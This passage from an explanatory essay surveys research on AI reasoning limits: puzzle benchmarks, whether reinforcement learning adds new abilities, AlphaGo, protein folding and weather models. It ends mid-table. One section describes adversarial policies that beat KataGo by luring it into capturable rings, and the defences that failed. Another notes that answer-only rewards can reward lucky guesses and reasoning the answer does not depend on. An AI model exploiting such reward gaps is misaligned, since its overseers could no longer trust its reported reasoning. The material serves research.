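Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were two of the main models in the Apple study, so giving up could account for part of its results, but not all of them. Shojaee and colleagues excluded answers that didn't follow the required format and found wrong moves long before the end of the solution, typically around move 40 with eight discs and within the first 100 moves with ten.

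Training a model to keep going also doesn't help much by itself. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful solutions that contained no comments about limited space. With seven discs, the rate of such comments fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two puzzles in 30, up from one.

Shortening the answers didn't remove the problem either. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still had difficulty at around eight discs.

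### Slips in a method the model knows

The table of success rates suggests another explanation, that small errors accumulate over many moves. A model that gets 99.5% of its moves right will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with six discs and almost never with ten. Cutting its error rate to a fifth raises the apparent limit by only about two discs, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

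Shojaee and colleagues reply that random errors are not the main cause. When they reran DeepSeek R1 without randomness in its choice of words, it failed at eight discs, whereas with randomness it had solved 18% of those puzzles. This rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, but not the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise earlier in the calculation and don't depend on randomness in the output.

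Raju and Netrapalli tested the Tower of Hanoi directly. They gave their models a simple rule for which disc to move at each step, and labelled the discs at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy fell in the same way as in their other tasks. Because the models had been given the rule, the difficulty must have been in carrying it out. That also explains why providing the solution method didn't help in the Apple study, since a model that already knows the method can still make mistakes in applying it.

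A system can compensate for errors by checking its work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a model would need an error rate no higher than about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of success. The system split the task into single moves and had language models vote on each one. Its designers supplied the division into steps, so its success is evidence that it can carry out a method reliably, not that it can find one.

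### Short puzzles that models failed

Slips and output length can't explain the results on River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, but the models in the Apple study mostly failed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move by about the fourth.

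The original study also included larger versions that, as Lawsen pointed out, have no solution: those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they correctly note that this leaves the failures at three pairs unexplained. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. This is some of the better evidence that those models relied on familiar cases.

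Just months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that it had little difficulty with puzzles using a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across, and that it also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The larger puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty therefore depended much more on the number of possible wrong moves than on the size of the puzzle.

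### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for famous puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. I agree that this test is weak evidence that a model can work out a rule. But it does show that a model can fail to list all 32,767 moves and still be able to state the rule that generates them.

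Access to tools also changes the results on less familiar problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuits of increasing depth, where each result depends on earlier ones. Both collapsed on deep circuits without tools, but their accuracy per step stayed much more stable when they could write and run code. The improvement counts as the model's own ability if the question is what AI systems can do, but not if the question is what a network can compute internally.

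### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles sorted into levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Both did better than the other models on River Crossing. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still performed well at level 4. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

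Utsho and colleagues argue that as puzzles grow, a model's accuracy should fall gradually if it is really reasoning and abruptly if it is matching patterns. They found abrupt failures and concluded that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. But the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi grows exponentially with the number of disks, so a model that follows the correct method with a small, constant error rate per move also fails abruptly. An abrupt drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

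GPT-5 Pro solved SAT problems, a class of logic puzzles that includes 3-SAT, up to level 6, but it solved Sudoku only at the easiest level, where most of the other models failed. A general method for SAT would also solve Sudoku, so this gap suggests that GPT-5 Pro's skill was narrower than its SAT scores imply. Puzzle size could also explain the gap, because the standard translation of a 9-by-9 Sudoku into SAT uses 729 variables. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two puzzles at the same number of variables and record where the first mistake occurs.

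## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Many of the models in the puzzle experiments had learned to write long chains of thought partly through reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. This training might let a model find solutions that were in none of its training text, or it might only make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Since 2025 researchers have tried to settle this mainly by comparing how many attempts a model needs to solve a problem before and after training.

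### Training against a verifier

Training usually starts from a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier checks them. In mathematics the verifier may just compare the final answer with the known one, while in programming it runs the code on test cases. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

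A common method, GRPO, scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Gradient descent then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

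If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is less of a problem in Go, where one side wins every game even if both play at random.

### The chance of success in k attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, ten thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per attempt is 10^-12, that falls to about 1 in 100 million.

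A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Researchers usually draw more than k answers to each problem and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If two of four answers are correct, only one of the six possible pairs contains no correct answer, so pass@2 is 5/6.

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it can produce any answer that fits within its output limit. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore treat a solution as accessible only if its probability is above some threshold. The threshold matters because repeated sampling is practical only if the model already gives good answers a high enough probability. A program that picked 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular solution, on average, once in 10^1000 attempts.

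### What ten thousand attempts can find

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at mathematics and programming problems. They allowed 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, because each attempt there involves many steps.

| Model | Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved in many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
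| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | Competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The DeepSeek model solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. The Pythia models' failure at programming shows that repeated sampling can fail when the starting probability of a correct answer is too low. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

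Many attempts are of little use without a way to recognise a correct one. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But picking an answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model raised the share solved only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Test cases and proof checkers avoid this difficulty because they check each candidate automatically.

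### Base models that overtake trained ones

The main evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

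In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Two invented problems show how both trends can occur together. Suppose training raises the chance of solving the first problem in one attempt from 20% to 80%, but lowers it for the second from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. This could happen if training made the model favour a method that suits the first problem over one that suits the second. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds a mathematical model of this kind, in which the language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. The paper proves when such a shift expands or shrinks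 the set of solvable problems.

Yue and colleagues also compared the problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, another version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 after training, while the base model had solved those 19 and four more. However, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its success rate at every number of attempts, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the smaller model rarely produced.

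*What Broke & Why* (2026), a replication, found the same crossover in a larger model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be due to a single problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how an RL-trained model's answers differ from its base model's. They had the base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

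That suggests the base model already had most of the necessary skills. But 4% of an average answer is still about 250 tokens, and when Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at those points and kept the "Alright" opening, accuracy was only 14.7%. Training had therefore taught the model something about which choices to make, even if each choice was already available.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

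AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that a base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, while its trained version solved 83.3%. Since random guessing would beat both, that comparison can't show which model reasons better.

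Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A language model checked each solution several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its hardest decisions by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

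They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of attempts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 more than that and faulty ones 0.16 less, so training favours sound reasoning overall. But a lucky guess still earns the full reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from its tests that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or that another model can work out the answer from that reasoning.

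Lucky guesses can't account for all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues took the hardest solvable problems from a set of school mathematics questions and read every solution that reached the right answer. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The AIME results probably exaggerate the base models' ability, but the finding that training can narrow the range of solvable problems doesn't depend on them.

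### Cases where training finds something new

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had been too short and too focused on mathematics. Their method, ProRL, trains a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and includes steps to keep its answers varied. They reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way solved problems that its starting model could not, especially where the starting model was weak.

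Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested this with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would produce some gains and losses, because a model can easily miss a problem that it solves once in several thousand attempts. But chance should affect both models about equally, so it doesn't explain why losses were more than three times as common as gains.

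The results varied a lot between tasks. On one graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts shown. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

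In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer example of a new ability. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes into a small programming language that no model could have seen. One type of problem required a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a particular sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and solved none of them.

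Training with ordinary pass/fail rewards failed because no attempt succeeded. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct, and they switched to pass/fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then suddenly rose to almost 100%. The trained model solved all the test problems.

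12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000, so they don't prove that the model's chance of success was zero. But going from less than 1 in 4,000 to nearly every time is in practice a new ability, even if it can also be described as making an existing answer more likely.

Later studies have also found gains with many attempts:

- *Writing program specifications.* *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal statements of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts, 33 problems were solved only by the trained model and one only by its starting model. The trained model did better with 8 attempts than the starting model with 256.
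- *Searching for information in several steps.* In *KARL* (2026), the trained model did better with two attempts than its base model with 16. The base model might still catch up with hundreds.
- *Recalling facts.* *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a large advantage for trained models up to 64 attempts, but it shrank towards 256. Training had apparently made facts that the models already stored easier to retrieve.

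The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning brought little benefit at large k when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Reinforcement learning directly from an early version of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 32 attempts is a small number, so the early model may only have become more likely to produce answers it already gave occasionally.

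A few worked examples can help reinforcement learning find solutions it would otherwise miss. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave it worked solutions to 20 of these problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that trial and error discovered the methods.

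### New combinations of old skills

A model could also find new solutions by combining skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. Models trained with reinforcement learning could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they hadn't practised. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before they learned those that required a long chain.

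*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second used the answer to the first. The training also improved their results on chains of three problems. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of these chains, compared with 46.4% after training on single problems.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model combine algebra skills in chains of three to five problems only if the model had first studied examples with two. Without those examples, practice on the longer chains brought no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills. An earlier study had found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, so the need for examples may depend on the task and on how often the model combines skills correctly by chance.

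### How the base model sets the cost

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a limit on learning by trial and error. Their measure of the base model's coverage is

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all questions x and answers y

where π_ref is the probability that the base model gives an answer and π* is its probability under the best model that training is allowed to reach. A large C means poor coverage. If the best model gives a certain answer half the time and the base model gives it with probability 10^-12, C is at least 5 × 10^11.

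They proved that, in the worst case, any method that explores by sampling from the models needs a number of samples on the order of at least

min(C, e^(R/β))

Here R is the largest possible reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty stops training from multiplying any answer's probability by more than e^(R/β), which is why the second term appears. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Such training takes less compute, but it could raise the probability of an answer from 10^-12 to only about 2 × 10^-8.

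A model can learn from few verified answers even when coverage is poor. If d numbers are enough to describe the best model in terms of known features, a method exists that gets within ε of the best result using only about d²/ε² rewards, regardless of coverage and ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million rewards. The difficulty is computing which answers to try. As with noisy parity, there can be enough information to identify the solution but no fast way to find it.

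*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) instead uses the mean of 1/p over all questions, where p is the base model's chance of answering a question correctly. A few hard questions can dominate this mean. If the model has a one-in-two chance on each of 99 questions and a one-in-a-million chance on the hundredth, the mean is about 10,000.

In experiments, the starting probability of success can strongly affect whether a model learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models only for producing one specific quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned to do it, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. With eight attempts per group, for example, about 25% of groups would contain a success at the higher rate, but only 4% would at the lower rate.

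*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that if the reward depends only on the final outcome, any method may need exponentially many rewards in the worst case to improve much on the base model. The proof assumes a simplified model in which training adjusts only how a fixed set of features affects the answer. Sun and colleagues got around the lack of successful attempts by giving partial credit, which led the model through programs that were increasingly close to correct.

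### Searching with backtracking

A long solution can be very unlikely even when each of its steps is fairly easy to find. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each next step right a quarter of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 4^20, or about 10^-12. But if the model could check each step before continuing, it would need about four tries per step, or 80 in all. Foster and colleagues prove a version of this advantage under additional assumptions. They show that the computation needed to explore step by step depends on the base model's coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers.

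In practice, a mistake may not become apparent until several steps later. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua addressed this in 2025 with a method called the Diligent Learner, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) summarises. The model must produce a correct next step with at least some fixed probability, and when it reaches a dead end, it must learn to return to the last point from which it can still complete the solution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved that a search with these abilities can avoid exponential growth in the number of attempts.

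Returning to the right point matters because a search that backs up one step at a time can waste a lot of work. If it took a wrong turn five steps ago and tries four continuations at every step, it may explore 4^5 = 1,024 dead ends before it returns to the mistake. A model that recognises where it went wrong can skip nearly all of them. SAT solvers gain much of their speed in a similar way.

The method still depends on how likely the base model is to produce each step. If one of the 20 steps requires an idea that the model produces with probability 10^-12, the model will need about a trillion tries at that step, however well it backtracks.

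## Go, proteins and weather

The board game Go, the shapes of proteins and the weather are the best-known cases of machine learning working in an enormous space of possibilities. Simulation and statistics contributed differently to each. Go programs learned from simulated games. AlphaFold learned the shapes of proteins from measurements, without simulating how they fold. Learned weather models now compete with the kind of physical simulation that helped produce their training data.

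### Two cuts to the tree of moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones by enclosing them. Each point is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 1.7 × 10^172, arrangements. About 1.2% of these are legal. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10^170, without listing them. Their program built up the board in stages, grouped partial boards that could continue in the same ways, and counted each group as a whole.

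To find the best move in Go by exhaustive search, a program would have to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are about 250^150, or 10^360, sequences.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, reduced this number in two ways, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on plausible moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. If a program considered only five moves per turn and stopped after eight turns, it would examine 5^8, or 390,625, sequences.

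The policy network first learned from 30 million positions in human games, and it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. When the value network learned from complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network had memorised how particular games ended. Silver and colleagues then had the program play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap narrowed because simulation had supplied far more separate games than the human records contained.

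AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### Self-play without human games

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it chose each move:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a path through the moves it has already explored. At each turn it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability from the network and N is the number of earlier visits.
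2. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there and gives a probability for each next move.
3. The program adds this estimate to the averages for every move on the path.
4. After 1,600 repetitions, it plays one of the moves it visited most.

The bonus stops the search from ignoring moves that look bad at first. A favoured move with P = 0.4 and 39 visits gets a bonus proportional to 0.4/40 = 0.01, while an unvisited move with P = 0.02 gets 0.02. The program will try the unlikely move unless the favoured move's average value is high enough to outweigh its smaller bonus.

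The search usually picks better moves than the network would on its own, so its results can serve as training data. After each batch of games, gradient descent adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict each game's winner. The improved network then guides a better search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

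A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 positions per move, it examined at most 7 × 10^12 positions, or about one in every 3 × 10^157 legal positions. That sample is too small for a program to play well just by looking up stored positions.

This version's ratings help separate the contributions of statistics and simulation. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network without search was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui. With five seconds of search per move, the rating rose to 5,185. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. So the learned network was strong by itself, but it needed to simulate games forward to become superhuman.

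The self-taught program also did more than imitate human players. A network with the same design, trained on human games, predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but was losing to it within 24 hours.

The method also worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72.

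### Beating a superhuman program with bad moves

Self-play covers only the kinds of position that a program reaches against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in other kinds of position. They tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. When searching ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

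The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it won 97.3% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, which is normally a hopeless disadvantage.

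KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. But after further training against such versions, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries:

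- *More practice with rings.* KataGo's developer kept adding such positions to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat an earlier version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.
- *Repeated attack and defence.* The researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move. Training the new adversary took less than 5% of the defender's computation.
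- *A different kind of network.* KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A program with a transformer instead was also vulnerable to rings.

*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two kinds of network and reports that a ring-building adversary's success rate fell sharply from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues' results show why such a defence also needs testing against adversaries trained to beat it.

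Almost every position in the middle of a Go game is new, so novelty alone doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the network learns from self-play a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. Two copies of KataGo rarely build rings when they play each other, so their games seldom expose the mistake. More search helps, but the same faulty network evaluates the positions that the search reaches.

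Learning theory's guarantees don't apply here, because an opponent deliberately chooses positions unlike those in the training data. The results support sceptics who say that superhuman average performance doesn't prove that a network has learned the general rule. But human amateurs can learn to handle rings from far fewer games, so the results don't support the claim that the space is too large for learning.

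### Levinthal's paradox

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. The estimate of 10^300 possible shapes comes from the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), he considered a protein of 150 amino acids with 450 adjustable angles, 300 of which are rotations of the chain. Ten settings for each rotation would give his figure. Since proteins fold in seconds, he estimated that they could try at most about 10^8 shapes while folding.

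This contrast became known as Levinthal's paradox, although he suggested a solution in the same talk. Nearby parts of the chain quickly form stable contacts, and these guide the rest of the folding.

Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, used a simple model to show how little guidance is necessary. It is enough that locally wrong arrangements cost a few kT more energy than right ones, where kT is roughly the energy of random heat motion. Suppose that each of 100 bonds has one right position and two wrong ones:

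- *Without a bias*, each bond is right a third of the time. All 100 are right at once with a probability of one in 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47.
- *With a penalty of 2kT*, each wrong position is only e^−2, or 0.135, times as likely as the right one. Each bond is then right with probability 1/(1 + 2 × 0.135), or 79%, and all 100 are right with a probability of about one in 25 billion.

If each bond moves on the order of a billion times a second, the chain with the penalty reaches the right shape within about a second.

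*Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* compares a protein's unbiased search for its folded shape to a ball rolling at random over a flat golf course with one hole. A course with room for 2^100 holes would be much bigger than the solar system. The article argues that the common answer, that the real landscape is a funnel sloping towards the hole, doesn't resolve the paradox on its own.

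### Why hard folding problems don't stop proteins

Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape can be NP-hard even in very simplified models. In one, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, the chain has to lie on a grid, and the goal is to place as many water-repelling amino acids as possible next to each other. Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard in two and three dimensions. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* proves similar results for minimising the energy of molecules.

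These theorems cover the worst case among all possible chains, including chains that no living thing produces. A protein that took years to fold, or folded into a different shape each time, would usually be useless to a cell, so evolution has favoured chains whose parts don't pull in conflicting directions. According to *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, energy landscape theory describes the result as a strong bias towards the final shape. Levinthal doubted that a random chain of 150 amino acids would need to have a unique shape.

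He also doubted that a protein always reaches its lowest-energy shape. It might settle into another shape that is stable enough to last. If the lowest-energy shape is too hard for some proteins to reach, they won't reach it. A program that predicts the shapes proteins actually take therefore doesn't need to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest-energy one.

*The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* considers whether the success of machine learning on proteins might indicate that P = NP. It concludes that, more likely, real protein folding is not NP-complete, because proteins visit only a tiny part of the search space.

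### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms. It was trained mainly on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, often spending years on a single one. There are 20^150, or about 10^195, possible sequences of 150 amino acids, so the training data cover a negligible share of the possible inputs. Each of these sequences also has 10^300 candidate structures.

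AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 90 touch when the protein folds. A mutation that puts a larger amino acid at position 20 may stop the protein from working unless position 90 gets a smaller one. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they are close in space. Counting these joint changes is statistics in the narrow sense, but the network also has to combine many uncertain clues into one consistent shape for a protein that was not in its training data.

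AlphaFold shows that a system can predict the result of a physical process without simulating it. AlphaFold passes its prediction through the network several times to refine it, but these passes don't represent stages of folding, and it doesn't calculate how forces move the atoms over time. In Go, by contrast, simulation produced the training data and guided the choice of moves.

The main test was CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that biologists have measured but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached what Hassabis calls atomic accuracy, an average error of less than one ångström, about the width of an atom. The organisers declared the problem solved. DeepMind later predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

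That success was in predicting single, fixed shapes. Many proteins change shape as they work, and some have parts with no stable shape, so one static prediction can't describe them fully. Proteins with few known relatives also provide fewer clues like the one from positions 20 and 90. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and RNA. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that AlphaFold 3 models interactions in pairs, while a living cell has long chains of interactions among many molecules. He hopes to simulate a whole cell eventually, perhaps starting with yeast.

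### Forecasts that learn from simulations

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid, uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and pressure will change over a few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the desired day. A learned model takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state several hours later, and uses that prediction as its next starting point. This is still simulation in the scientist's sense, but the model learns the rule for each step from data instead of using physical equations.

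Most of those data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF made it by running a physical weather model over past decades and correcting it with observations. Where observations were sparse, the values depend heavily on the physical model. So although learned forecasts are an alternative to running a physical simulation each day, they depend on earlier physical simulations.

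Learned models now outperform the leading physical ones on average, with a fraction of the computation. But averages can hide failures on rare storms, because tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared forecasts for 178 cyclones. Each system produced about 50 forecasts per storm, so the researchers could also test how well it represented uncertainty.

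| Forecasting system | Storms | Share of storms on which it beat ECMWF's physical forecasts of location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 from 2021–2023 | 58% |
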